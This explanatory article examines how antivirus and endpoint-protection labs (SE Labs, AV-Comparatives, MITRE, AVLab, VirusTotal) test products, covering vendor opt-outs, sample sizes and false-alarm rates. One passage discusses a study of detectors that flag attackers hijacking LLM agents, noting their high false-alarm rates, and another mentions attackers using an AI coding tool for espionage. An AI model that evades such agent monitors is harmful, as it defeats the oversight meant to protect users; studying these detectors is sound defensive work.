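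Earlier rounds show that the total rating falls only slightly when a product misses more targeted attacks. In September 2025, Webroot stopped 22 of 25 targeted attacks and received a 97% rating and an AAA award. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Factsheet Webroot Antivirus* (2026) gives 20 of 25 and 95% for January to March 2026. By the April–June round, Webroot's targeted misses had risen from three in September to ten, but its rating had fallen by only six percentage points.

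Webroot may not have become worse, because the later attacks may have been harder. Nine other products appear in both the September and the April–June reports, and their combined misses of targeted attacks rose from 6 to 16. Also, 25 attacks are too few to measure such a change precisely.

### A product that stops no targeted attack

Suppose that a product blocks every general attack, neither detects nor stops a single targeted one, and raises no false alarms. It earns 300 points for the 75 blocks, loses 125 for the 25 compromises and collects all 680 points for harmless items:

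(300 − 125 + 680) / 1,080 = 855 / 1,080 ≈ 79%

SE Labs would colour this result yellow, the middle of its three bands, which runs from 75% up to 85%. If the product detected all 25 intrusions but still let each one run to the end, its rating would rise to about 81%. The Protection Accuracy Rating is more revealing because it leaves out the harmless software. The original hypothetical product would score 44% on it (175 of 400 points). The number of targeted attacks stopped, 0 of 25, shows the product's failure even more clearly.

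SE Labs publishes these counts, calls the point values its own opinion, and invites readers to make their own ratings from the raw data. If protection and harmless software count equally, for instance, Malwarebytes scores 95% and Scanguard 93%, which reverses their order. Webroot falls to 89%.

The split of 75 general and 25 targeted attacks is SE Labs' choice, not an estimate of what users face, so a reader who reweights the results has to judge which attacks are likely. The report also doesn't describe the targeted attacks individually. Even after reweighting, a buyer can't tell whether Webroot's ten misses came from ten different weaknesses or from one technique that the testers used ten times.

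### The enterprise products

The enterprise results are much closer together. In SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), all six products detected all 100 attacks and raised no false alarms. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Trellix also stopped every attack, while Sophos failed to stop one targeted attack and Microsoft failed to stop two. Protection scores ranged from 384 to 400 points, total ratings were 99% or 100%, and all six products received AAA.

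The home and enterprise tests mostly cover different vendors, so their results don't show that enterprise products protect far better than home products. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a record kept by the industry's testing standards organisation, treats the home, small-business and enterprise tests as one round and includes SE Labs' statement that each product faced the same threats. Only Kaspersky, Sophos and Microsoft had products under the same brand in both the home and the enterprise report. Kaspersky missed no targeted attacks in either test, Sophos missed two in the home test and one in the enterprise test, and Microsoft missed three in the home test and two in the enterprise test. Microsoft's two versions ran the same client and engine software. The four home products that stopped the fewest attacks (Webroot, TotalAV, Scanguard and Panda) had no counterpart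 in the enterprise test. SE Labs chooses products it thinks will interest its readers. According to SE Labs' *Endpoint Protection Test Plan 2024 Q3* (2024), it doesn't charge vendors for the testing, though it sells them consultancy and the right to use its logos.

Six products scored so close to the maximum that the total rating is almost useless for telling which one is best. The individual deductions are a little more informative. Besides the point for the leftover trace, Trellix lost two points for two targeted attacks that ran briefly before it stopped them. Sophos and Microsoft recognised malicious processes in the attacks they missed and tried to block them, but the intruder carried on by other means. SE Labs concludes that blocking an attack outright at the start works better than reacting strongly once it is under way. Only three successful attacks in the enterprise test support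 that conclusion, although many of the intrusions in the home test followed a similar course.

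## Tests built on staged attacks, and which vendors take part

SE Labs stages a quarter of its attacks itself. AV-Comparatives runs two tests that consist entirely of staged attacks, and MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a well-known programme of the same kind. In tests on collected malware, vendors may already have seen the files, and staged attacks remove that advantage. But vendors can usually choose whether to take part, so the published results cover only those that agreed.

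### New files, known tools

A simple way to recognise a known malicious file is by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. AV-Comparatives (2026) tested how such changes affected 14 consumer products, using 7,579 samples from 126 publicly documented "advanced persistent threats", groups that break into chosen targets and try to stay there unnoticed. Every product detected more than 99% of the original samples when they ran. The laboratory then made minor changes to the files that altered their hashes but not their behaviour, and some products detected fewer of them. The announcement doesn't give the size of the drop.

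For a staged attack, the laboratory builds a new malicious program, so the vendor cannot have that exact file in its database. The product has to recognise something more general, such as the way a tool hides its code or what the program does once it runs. But the tools are usually well known, as in SE Labs' targeted attacks. AV-Comparatives uses free and commercial attack frameworks that are popular with professional security testers and criminals.

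### Fifteen attempts to take control

In September and October 2025, AV-Comparatives tried 15 attacks on each of eight consumer products, running them with default settings on fully updated Windows 11 machines. AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) counts an attack as successful if it opens a stable channel for controlling the machine remotely. The testers stop once they confirm that the channel works, whereas SE Labs goes on to steal files or passwords. AV-Comparatives thinks a product, like a good burglar alarm, should respond when someone breaks in rather than when they start stealing.

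The 15 attacks combine five ways of getting in with three sets of tools. The attacker emails a link, emails an attachment, uses stolen login details, exploits a trusted partner's access or brings the malware in on a removable drive. Five attacks use one free framework, five use another, and five use commercial tools. All 15 encode or encrypt their malicious code. Some also imitate legitimate programs or interfere with the monitoring that security products depend on.

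AV-Comparatives refused vendors' requests for advance details of the attacks. It also doesn't let a product pass by blacklisting the laboratory's servers or by blocking scripts and attachments indiscriminately. None of the eight products blocked harmless actions in the accompanying false-alarm test.

| Product | Attacks stopped (of 15) | Detected before running | Detected during or after launch | Award |
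|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 15 | 13 | 2 | ADVANCED+ |
| ESET | 15 | 11 | 4 | ADVANCED+ |
| Norton | 13 | 9 | 4 | ADVANCED+ |
| Avast | 13 | 8 | 4 | ADVANCED+ |
| AVG | 13 | 8 | 4 | ADVANCED+ |
| G Data | 13 | 8 | 5 | ADVANCED+ |
| Kaspersky | 13 | 6 | 7 | ADVANCED+ |
| Avira | 12 | 4 | 8 | ADVANCED |

(Avast and AVG have 13 points but only 12 detections each. Presumably one attack failed without an alert, which the laboratory also counts as protection.)

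Of the 105 detections, 67 came before the malware ran. So although the files were new, the products often detected familiar features in them. A staged attack is a harder test than a file the vendor has already catalogued, but not necessarily a hard one for static analysis.

The products missed 13 of the 120 attempts, and nine of those misses involved the commercial tools, possibly because vendors find these tools harder to obtain and study. But AVG and Norton are rebranded versions of Avast, and all three products each missed two commercial-tool attacks. If they count as one product, the commercial tools account for five of nine misses, which is too few to establish much.

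A consumer product needs to stop only five of the 15 attacks to earn STANDARD, the lowest of the three awards above TESTED. AV-Comparatives justifies this low threshold by saying many consumer products do not protect effectively against such threats.

The enterprise edition of *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* tested six business products against the same 15 attacks. Bitdefender, CrowdStrike and ESET stopped all 15, Avast and Kaspersky stopped 13, and NetSecurity stopped nine. Certification required eight. NetSecurity was the only one of the six to use default settings throughout, which may partly explain its low score. Most vendors left out or switched off their endpoint detection and response (EDR) components, which record activity on a machine so that security staff can investigate it. AV-Comparatives suggests they did so because the same settings apply to all the year's business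 tests, and some EDR functions slow the machine down or raise more false alarms.

### Scores of the willing

AV-Comparatives let the vendors in its consumer series opt out of the Advanced Threat Protection Test before it started. The eight products in the table come from vendors that took part. AV-Comparatives says these vendors are confident in their products and that some of the others are still improving theirs before joining.

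The average score can rise when vendors who expect to do badly leave the test. Suppose ten products would stop 15, 14, 13, 13, 12, 10, 8, 7, 5 and 3 of the 15 attacks, an average of 10, or 67%. The vendors can try similar tools on their own products in private, so they have a rough idea of how they would do. If the five who expect to stop fewer than 12 attacks leave, the other five average 13.4, or 89%, although no product has improved.

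The eight real consumer products also averaged 13.4. A reader can't tell from their scores alone whether all the products in the series would have averaged 13 or 10. The laboratory's remark that many consumer products protect poorly against these attacks fits the lower figure better, since no published product stopped fewer than 12. But the laboratory based that remark on its general experience, not on published scores for the absent products.

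Many vendors may have stayed out. Of the 20 products in AV-Comparatives' file test of March 2026, 13 do not appear in the autumn 2025 results, including those from Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro. Some of the 13 may not have belonged to the 2025 series. A product's absence does not show that it would have failed, because vendors can have other reasons to opt out and there is no record of how their products would have done.

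### Fifty intrusions in three phases

AV-Comparatives' other staged test, the *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), covers only business products and follows an intruder much further. Twelve products each faced 50 attack scenarios. In each scenario, the intruder tries to gain a foothold on one machine, then to spread through the network, and finally to steal data or cause damage. If the product doesn't stop the attack in one phase, the scenario moves on to the next.

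The laboratory built the scenarios from public reports on real attackers' methods, without copying any one group's operations exactly. In one scenario, the intruder gets in through a phishing email, moves to a second workstation, steals an administrator's login details there and uses them to take credit-card data from a server. The vendors helped configure their own products but did not know exactly when the test would happen or what the attacks would be.

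AV-Comparatives scores two abilities separately. An "active response" stops the attack automatically and reports it, while a "passive response" only reports it so that staff can act. Each score is the average of the shares of scenarios the product has handled by the end of the first, second and third phases. Check Point, for example, automatically stopped 88% of attacks in the first phase and all of them by the end of the second, so its active score is (88 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 96.0%. Its passive score was 95.3%, for a combined average of 95.7%. Certification requires at least 92%, and the estimated cost of using the product must not be too high.

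| Product | Stopped in phase 1 | Stopped by end of phase 2 | Stopped by end of phase 3 | Combined score | Estimated five-year cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | $210 |
| VIPRE | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | $230 |
| ESET | 90% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | $2,132 |
| Kaspersky | 86% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | $2,846 |
| G Data | 86% | 100% | 100% | 95.3% | $1,620 |
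| Vendor B (not certified) | 80% | 94% | 100% | 91.7% | $6,135 |
| Vendor A (not certified) | 74% | 94% | 100% | 89.7% | $4,370 |

All 12 products, including the two that failed, eventually stopped all 50 attacks. Vendor A, which let 13 of the 50 intruders past the first phase, could therefore truthfully advertise 100% prevention. The certification threshold also allows some late responses. A product whose active and passive figures are both 76% in the first phase and 100% afterwards scores exactly 92%. It could let 12 intruders start to spread through the network and still qualify, if its costs were acceptable.

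Most of the total in the cost column comes from the laboratory's assumptions rather than the product's price. AV-Comparatives assumes a company with 5,000 machines and a cost of $4.4 million for a complete breach. It adds a share of that sum to a product's cost whenever the product responds late, and it also adds a cost for false alarms. ESET's list price was $152 per machine. Its late responses added $660, and its false alarms in two or three harmless scenarios added $1,320. A company that can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes would calculate a very different total.

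In the 2026 round, 11 of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), a machine-generated news brief, reports that the test began in May 2026 and again used 50 multi-stage scenarios, some of them built with the help of AI, and that the certified products scored at least 92%. The pass rate was 79%, down from 83% (10 of 12) the year before. The lower rate only weakly supports the claim that this was the "toughest" test so far, because the set of products changed and one more pass would have raised the rate to 86%.

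AV-Comparatives' announcement opens by describing a state-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate up to 90% of an espionage campaign. Building some test scenarios with AI is a sensible response and may help the laboratory produce more varied attacks, but it doesn't by itself make the test adaptive.

In the EPR test, vendors that fail can stay anonymous, as Vendors A and B did in 2025. This distorts the results less than an opt-out does, because the bad scores stay in the table. But if a product isn't among those certified, a buyer can't tell whether it failed or never took part.

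The same uncertainty affects lists of certificates. AV-Comparatives also tests EDR products with blocking switched off, to see what they would show an investigator. Seven products took part in 2025 and five met the requirements, according to AV-Comparatives' *Why Transparent, Comparable, and Reliable Security Testing Matters*. For 2026, AV-Comparatives (2026) announced nine certified products, which would be an excellent result if ten had taken part but a mediocre one if 18 had.

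### MITRE's evaluations without a winner

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2019, it imitates the behaviour of known attack groups and publishes what each product detected or blocked at each step. An older page, MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations*, states that there are "no scores, rankings, or ratings". The 2025 round, the first in which MITRE (2025) imitated an attack on cloud systems, did not rank vendors either.

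MITRE has traditionally told participants in advance which groups it will imitate. AV-Comparatives contrasts this with its own EPR test, where it keeps the attackers secret, and criticises MITRE for allowing product settings that may be impractical in daily use. AV-Comparatives has an interest in this comparison because it runs a competing test, but advance notice does give vendors time to study the groups' published methods. This matters little if the test is meant to help vendors improve their products, but it can mislead buyers who assume the attack was a surprise.

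There is no official ranking, so vendors make their own. SecurityWeek quotes Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester warning that vendors who boast of 100% are probably showing only the favourable parts of their results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* (2025) notes that MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes are better, so a buyer who wants to avoid these claims has to work through the step-by-step results.

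Participation in the MITRE evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part, and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. CrowdStrike, ESET, Sophos and Trend Micro were among the vendors that stayed.

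These withdrawals may have removed strong products as well as weak ones. Palo Alto Networks (2025) points out that its product had detected 100% of the techniques in the previous two evaluations. The company also took part in AV-Comparatives' EPR test in the summer of 2025, where its product scored 99.0%. A vendor with a perfect record can only match it or do worse by returning, and preparing for an evaluation takes engineers' time. The remaining 11 may therefore have been better or worse on average than the full field.

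MITRE attributes the changes in vendor participation to the programme's natural rhythm and to vendors' own priorities, and it has promised to involve vendors more closely in the 2026 round. Its notice for a security conference in March, *RSAC 2026* (2026), advertised a new format with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". Common scores should make it harder for every participant to claim to have won, but they may also give vendors who expect a low score another reason to stay away.

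### The same attacks for everyone

None of these tests includes an adaptive attacker. AV-Comparatives prepares 15 or 50 attacks and uses the same ones against every product. When a product blocks an attack, the laboratory records the block and moves on to the next attack. It doesn't work out what the product detected, change that part and try again until the attack gets through. SE Labs' targeted attacks and MITRE's imitation of a particular group have the same limitation.

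AV-Comparatives reserves the right to take countermeasures against a product only if it notices the product adapting to the test environment, for example by recognising something particular to the laboratory's machines. These countermeasures keep vendors from gaming the test, but they don't show how a product would cope with an attacker who had studied it.

Vendors do most of the adapting in these tests. After the Advanced Threat Protection Test, the laboratory gives each vendor enough data to reproduce the attacks its product missed, and it expects vendors to have fixed many of these gaps by the time readers see the report. A product may therefore perform better against those 15 attacks than its published score indicates, but its performance against the next variation remains unknown.

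In the autumn 2025 results, an attacker who can make more attempts is much more likely to succeed, even without modifying any attack. A product that stopped 13 of the 15 attacks has an 87% chance of stopping an attacker who picks one of them at random and tries it once. An attacker who could try all 15 in turn would take control of machines running six of the eight consumer products, because only Bitdefender and ESET stopped every attack. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, but a string of alerts might lead the user to disconnect the machine or the vendor to add new detection. However, an attacker who can experiment on a private copy of the product doesn't have to raise those alerts on the victim's machine.

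The best argument for a fixed set of attacks is fairness. AV-Comparatives stresses that every vendor faces the same attack sequence, constraints and scoring. If the testers revised their attacks for each product, a low score might only mean that they had worked harder on that product or knew it better. A fixed set removes this difference in effort, so it is a reasonable choice for ranking products on known techniques. It doesn't make the attacks equally difficult for every product, since a technique may happen to avoid what one product monitors but not what another does.

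A laboratory could also make an adaptive test fair by attacking each product with the same effort instead of the same files, for example by giving equally skilled testers an equal number of attempts. The results would be noisier, because people vary more than files do. The test would also take a lot of work, since AV-Comparatives' testers already carry out all 15 attacks by hand on every product, even without revising any of them.

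## What sample sizes and false-alarm counts can show

Using the same attacks on every product makes a comparison fairer, but luck still affects the scores. Each laboratory tests a small selection of the attacks it could have used, and another selection would have given somewhat different results. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) notes that small samples are common in the security industry, even at major testing services, because realistic malicious and harmless files take a lot of time and money to collect. Readers can learn less from a score based on fewer cases. The number of cases also matters for false alarms, because even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

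### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a product has a true miss rate of p, meaning that it misses a share p of all the attacks from which the laboratory draws its cases. If the laboratory draws n cases at random and their outcomes are independent, the product stops all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, a product that misses 10% of attacks has about a 7% chance of stopping 25 in a row.

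The higher the true miss rate, the less likely a perfect score becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a product detects all n samples in a test, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A product with a higher miss rate could still detect every sample, but the chance of that is less than 1 in 20. For more than about 30 samples, the bound is close to 3/n.

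The table applies the formula to four tests. The AVLab figure comes from the lab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026), in which 14 of 17 products stopped every case.

| Test | Cases | Products with a perfect score | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, staged attacks on consumer products, autumn 2025 | 15 | Bitdefender, ESET | 18.1% |
| SE Labs, targeted attacks on home products, April–June 2026 | 25 | Kaspersky, Malwarebytes | 11.3% |
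| AV-Comparatives, business web test, March–April 2026 | 200 | Bitdefender, Elastic | 1.5% |
| AVLab, March 2026 | 421 | 14 of 17 products | 0.7% |

A perfect score on 15 attacks is thus compatible with a product that misses 18% of such attacks, though the true rate may well be close to zero. Even a perfect score on 200 cases doesn't rule out later misses. Bitdefender and Elastic each stopped all 200 in March and April but had missed one of 400 by the end of June, which could happen without either product getting worse.

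A perfect score is also weaker evidence when many products take the same test. If 20 products each had a true miss rate of 1.5%, on average one would stop all 200 cases by luck, and its vendor could advertise 100% protection.

### Related cases and shared engines

The formula assumes independent, random cases, which none of these tests really has. The laboratories don't choose their cases at random, so the bound applies at best to attacks chosen in the same way.

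A second problem is that test cases may be related. If AVLab's 421 cases came from only 40 malware families, and a product always recognised either every member of a family or none, the test would contain only 40 independent cases and the bound would rise from 0.7% to 7.2%. AV-Comparatives reduces this problem in its file test by grouping similar variants, but its 15 staged attacks use just three sets of tools. If a product stopped either every attack made with a set or none, there would be only three independent cases and the bound would be 63%. AVG's results were more mixed than that, since it missed two of the five attacks that used commercial tools and stopped the other three, so the right figure lies between 18% and 63%.

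Even the number of cases can be uncertain. AVLab's March page lists 334 "unique samples" at the top but 421 cases for each product. Its January page also lists 334 at the top but 395 cases for each product, so the number at the top is probably left over from an earlier month. If 334 were correct for March, the bound would be 0.9%.

Avast, AVG and Norton share an engine, so their matching scores in AV-Comparatives' March file test are closer to one result published three times than to three independent results. Sharing an engine doesn't change the bound for any one product.

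### Which gaps in a ranking are larger than chance

In the same test, F-Secure missed two files and VIPRE missed nine. If the two products were equally good, each of these 11 misses would be equally likely to belong to either product, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses split 2–9 or more unevenly about 6.5% of the time. That is slightly above the conventional 5% limit, so chance could explain the gap.

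The next product down, Malwarebytes, missed 41 files, as did K7 and Sophos. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 41 about once in 180,000 tries, so it isn't a serious explanation. This agrees with AV-Comparatives' grouping, which put the products with two to nine misses in the first cluster and those with 41 or 50 in the third. Chance would also rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the third and fourth clusters, 50 misses against 83 (about 0.5% of the time).

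The coin-toss calculation assumes that the two products missed different files. Readers can't check this because AV-Comparatives' report gives only the number of misses. If VIPRE missed the same two files as F-Secure and seven more, only those seven would distinguish the products, and a 7–0 split has a probability of 1.6%. But F-Secure and VIPRE are the best and worst of the 14 products in the first cluster, and the two extremes of any group will look further apart than two products picked in advance. The evidence that F-Secure did better is therefore weak whether or not the two products missed the same files.

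Clusters don't always match the results of a significance test, because the clustering method doesn't account for the number of test cases. In the web test of February to May 2026, Microsoft missed four cases and was in the top cluster, while ESET missed six and was in the cluster below. Two equally good products would differ by at least that much about 75% of the time.

With only 15 or 25 attacks, a test can't reliably distinguish two products unless the gap between their scores is very large. Two equally good products would show a gap at least as large as 15 of 15 against 13 of 15 about half the time. In the home test by SE Labs, Webroot missed ten targeted attacks and Kaspersky none, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tests. Webroot's decline since September 2025, from three misses to ten, is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a change that large about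 5% of the time, even if the attacks had been equally hard.

### AVLab's 99.6% threshold

Until the end of 2025, AVLab gave its EXCELLENT certificate to any product that stopped at least 99% of the month's malware. AVLab's *We are changing the certification thresholds in the Advanced-In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2025) raised the threshold to 99.6%, starting in 2026. AVLab considered requiring 100% but rejected it, because a product with a perfect score may have been lucky and might have missed a sample if ten more had been tested. It argues that differences of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points usually come from the choice of samples, so it gives all products scoring from 99.6% to 100% the same certificate and doesn't rank them.

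In a set of 421 cases, the old threshold allowed four misses and the new one allows one. In March, AVLab certified Avast and Trend Micro, which missed one case each (99.76%), but not Surfshark, which missed two (99.52%). In January, when the new rule first applied, Trend Micro missed three of 395 cases. Its score of 99.24% would have earned the certificate a month earlier. With fewer than 250 cases, a product would fail after a single miss.

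The change makes the certificate harder to get by luck. A product with a true miss rate of 1% would have passed a 421-case test about 59% of the time under the old rule, and passes about 8% of the time under the new one. But a very good product with a true miss rate of 0.2% now fails in about one month out of five. AVLab's argument about small differences also applies to its own cut-off, because Avast's one miss against Surfshark's two is no evidence that Avast protects better. Any fixed threshold has this problem, but a buyer can avoid much of it by looking at several months together.

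Larger monthly sets would also help. AVLab says it can't have them, partly because criminals release a limited number of unique threats and partly because each sample takes 10 to 11 minutes to process. At that speed, a machine running continuously for 30 days could process about 4,000 samples, so if each product has its own machine, the supply of fresh malware is probably the tighter limit.

### Malwarebytes at three laboratories

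Malwarebytes' results differed enough between tests to support very different opinions of the product. In AV-Comparatives' file test of March 2026, it missed 41 samples and was placed in the third cluster. At SE Labs a few weeks later, it stopped 74 of the 75 general attacks and was one of only two home products to stop all 25 targeted ones. AVLab recorded no misses for it in 816 cases in January and March.

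The two results conflict less than they seem to. Missing 41 of 10,000 files is a miss rate of 0.41%. A product with that rate would have about a 90% chance of stopping all 25 of SE Labs' targeted attacks, if those attacks were no harder to stop than the files. They are probably harder, but 25 attacks are too few to measure how much harder, and the true miss rate against them could be as high as 11.3%.

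The difference between the AV-Comparatives and AVLab results is a little more surprising. A product with a miss rate of 0.41% would have only about a 3.5% chance of missing nothing in 816 cases. The two laboratories' cases probably differ in difficulty, perhaps because AVLab's malware arrives through the browser, where web filters can help.

The results indicate that Malwarebytes protected less well than the first cluster against AV-Comparatives' files, and that it handled SE Labs' targeted attacks much better than Webroot did. They don't show that Malwarebytes is a weak product overall, or that it beats Norton or Sophos against targeted attacks, since those two each missed only two of the 25. Averaging the three laboratories' percentages would be misleading because they refer to different kinds of attack. Webroot, for example, also stopped all 816 of AVLab's cases but let in ten of SE Labs'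 25 targeted attacks.

Two of the laboratories agree that Malwarebytes raises more false alarms than most products. It had 23 at AV-Comparatives, where the average was 14, and blocked three of SE Labs' 100 harmless items, more than any other product. The two laboratories disagree about Panda, which had 54 false alarms at AV-Comparatives, by far the most, and none at SE Labs.

### One million files, 100 of them malicious

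The more harmless files outnumber malicious ones, the lower a detector's false-alarm rate needs to be. Suppose a company's computers encounter 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate flags 99 of the malicious files. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless files, so only about one alert in 100 is correct. The table shows the same detector with lower false-alarm rates.

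| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

All four detectors could truthfully advertise 99% detection. The company's staff would soon stop reading the first detector's alerts, but they would have good reason to investigate every alert from the last. In this example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

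Malware is the hard case because it needs such low false-alarm rates. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, put the requirement at 0.01% or lower. On a large industrial dataset from Sophos, at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, they expected earlier methods to detect 69% of malware, and their own best type of model detected 80%. In the example above, that model would produce 80 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Research that sets the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate does not test how detectors perform at these much lower rates.

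The same arithmetic applies wherever attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that look for signs of an attacker controlling an AI agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. False-alarm rates also depended heavily on which harmless cases were used, since several detectors flagged difficult ones more often than ordinary ones. A false-alarm rate, like a protection rate, is therefore specific to the files used in the test.

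The products with the most false alarms don't necessarily protect best, although AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* notes that blocking every unknown program is an easy way to detect a lot of malware. Some vendors have better detectors. In March, Panda had the most false alarms and the second-lowest protection rate, while Kaspersky had two false alarms and missed only three files.

### What the clean sets can resolve

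Laboratories measure false alarms on a "clean set", a collection of files or sites they believe to be harmless. Eight home products raised no false alarms on SE Labs' 100 harmless items, so by the same upper-bound calculation, their true false-alarm rates are below about 3%. In the million-file example, a rate of 3% would mean 30,000 false alerts. The SE Labs test can expose a product that often blocks popular software, but it can't distinguish an excellent false-alarm rate from a poor one that is still under 3%.

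Larger sets of harmless files put a much tighter bound on the false-alarm rate. An older version of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* describes drawing about 100,000 files at random from a collection of over 400,000, and allowing a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01%, or about ten files. If a product raised no false alarms on a set that size, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 0.003% if the files were independent, but many come from the same installers, so the real bound is looser. The current limit in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* is 0.05%, or about 500 false alarms in the million-file example. AV-TEST also uses hundreds of thousands of harmless test cases, along with several hundred popular websites.

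AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists every false alarm from the March test but doesn't state the size of the clean set, so readers can compare the products but can't calculate their false-alarm rates. The laboratory argues that the relative number is what matters, and that a product with 15 false alarms is probably more prone to them than one with two. The coin-toss calculation supports this, since a split that uneven would have a probability of about 0.2% if both products were equally prone to false alarms. AV-Comparatives starts to lower its awards at 11 false alarms, but the calculation doesn't support treating 10 and 11 differently.

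AV-Comparatives names the files behind false alarms, so a reader can check where two products overlap, which isn't possible for misses. Fortect had ten false alarms, and F-Secure had the same ten plus nine more. If the two lists were unrelated, a gap this large could easily be chance (about 14%). Because they overlap, only the nine extra files separate the products, and the probability that all nine would favour the same product by chance is only 0.4%. Even that figure exaggerates the evidence, because eight of the nine carry variants of one detection label, so a single component or setting may have caused nearly all of them.

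Products with different engines also make the same mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 flagged a package called Thinkgrinder. The package may simply look suspicious, but AV-Comparatives reports that vendors increasingly copy one another's detections, and that some defend a false alarm by pointing out that other products flag the file too.

The labs' different choices of harmless files probably explain much of Panda's contradictory record. SE Labs' 100 items are mostly of medium or high popularity. AV-Comparatives collects files from ordinary users' computers, download sites and magazine discs, and finds that false alarms usually involve files with fewer than 100 current users. A product that flags unfamiliar files would do well in SE Labs' test and badly in AV-Comparatives'. Even so, as of 2018, AV-Comparatives' set leaned towards newer and more widespread files than those on users' machines.

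Testers disagree about whether a false alarm on such an obscure file should count as much as one on a popular program. AMTSO's *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018) calls it simplistic to compare products by raw counts, and notes that one serious false alarm can do far more harm than a missed piece of malware. SE Labs weights its items by popularity for this reason. AV-Comparatives publishes popularity estimates but doesn't base its ratings on them alone, because a faulty rule that flags a rare file may later flag a common one. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither is likely to catch the worst cases. In April 2010, a major vendor's update labelled a Windows system file, svchost.exe, as malware and caused computers to restart endlessly. Vendors fix mistakes of that size very quickly, so a test run on a particular date will usually miss them.

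## What VirusTotal and other multi-engine scanners measure

A multi-engine scanner such as VirusTotal returns verdicts without running each file on a protected machine, so anyone with a collection of malware can quickly produce what looks like a test of 70 products. The verdicts help analysts judge whether a file is malicious, but they are a poor guide to how well each product works. Researchers also use them as ground truth for training and testing new detectors, which makes some published accuracy figures partly circular.

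### What happens to a submitted file

According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal forwards a file to the vendors, 71 at the time, only if it has no stored result for a file with the same hash. A stored result can be years old. In *MH-1M*, Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) used VirusTotal to label 1.34 million Android apps and found that most needed a fresh analysis.

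Each engine then returns one of several answers. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) lists eight, including "malicious", "undetected", "timeout", "failure" and "type-unsupported". The study found 97 engines in 971,000 reports on Android apps, but only 66 remained after the researchers removed those that could hardly ever handle the file type. The number of engines that examine a file therefore varies, and dividing the detections by a fixed total of 70 will give the wrong share. VirusTotal doesn't combine the answers into a single verdict, as *Maat* (2020) points out, so users have to decide how many detections are enough to call a file malicious.

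### The scanner's engine and the installed product

VirusTotal's command-line engines can look weaker than the installed products because they may lack behavioural detection, but other differences make them look stronger. VirusTotal reports that vendors very often configure their engines specifically for the service, with more aggressive rules or signatures that are still in testing. Some of the engines were also designed for network gateways, where false alarms are less visible to users, so vendors can flag more files.

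Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, compared 36 vendors' desktop products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. They made 60 new files from known ransomware with each of two commercial obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code without changing what it does. On average, a vendor's two versions disagreed on 25% of the files made with one tool and 29% of those made with the other. For 25 of the 36 vendors, the VirusTotal version detected more malware. The desktop version usually raised fewer false alarms. Connecting the desktop products to the internet reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

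This experiment compared only scans, so it didn't test whether behavioural detection would have stopped the ransomware. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) notes that a low count on VirusTotal doesn't mean an installed product would let the malware run. It adds that spam filters and web security products typically use command-line engines, as VirusTotal does. VirusTotal's results are probably closer to what those products would do than to what an installed antivirus product would do.

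### VirusTotal's rules for vendors

VirusTotal has objected to product comparisons for almost two decades. In 2007, a news item described a VirusTotal "experiment" in which a product from Finjan blocked a piece of malicious code that 32 rivals failed to block. In a reposted reply, VirusTotal (2012) said that it had run no such experiment and had never tried Finjan's product. It called claims of superiority based on a single sample inadequate and opportunistic.

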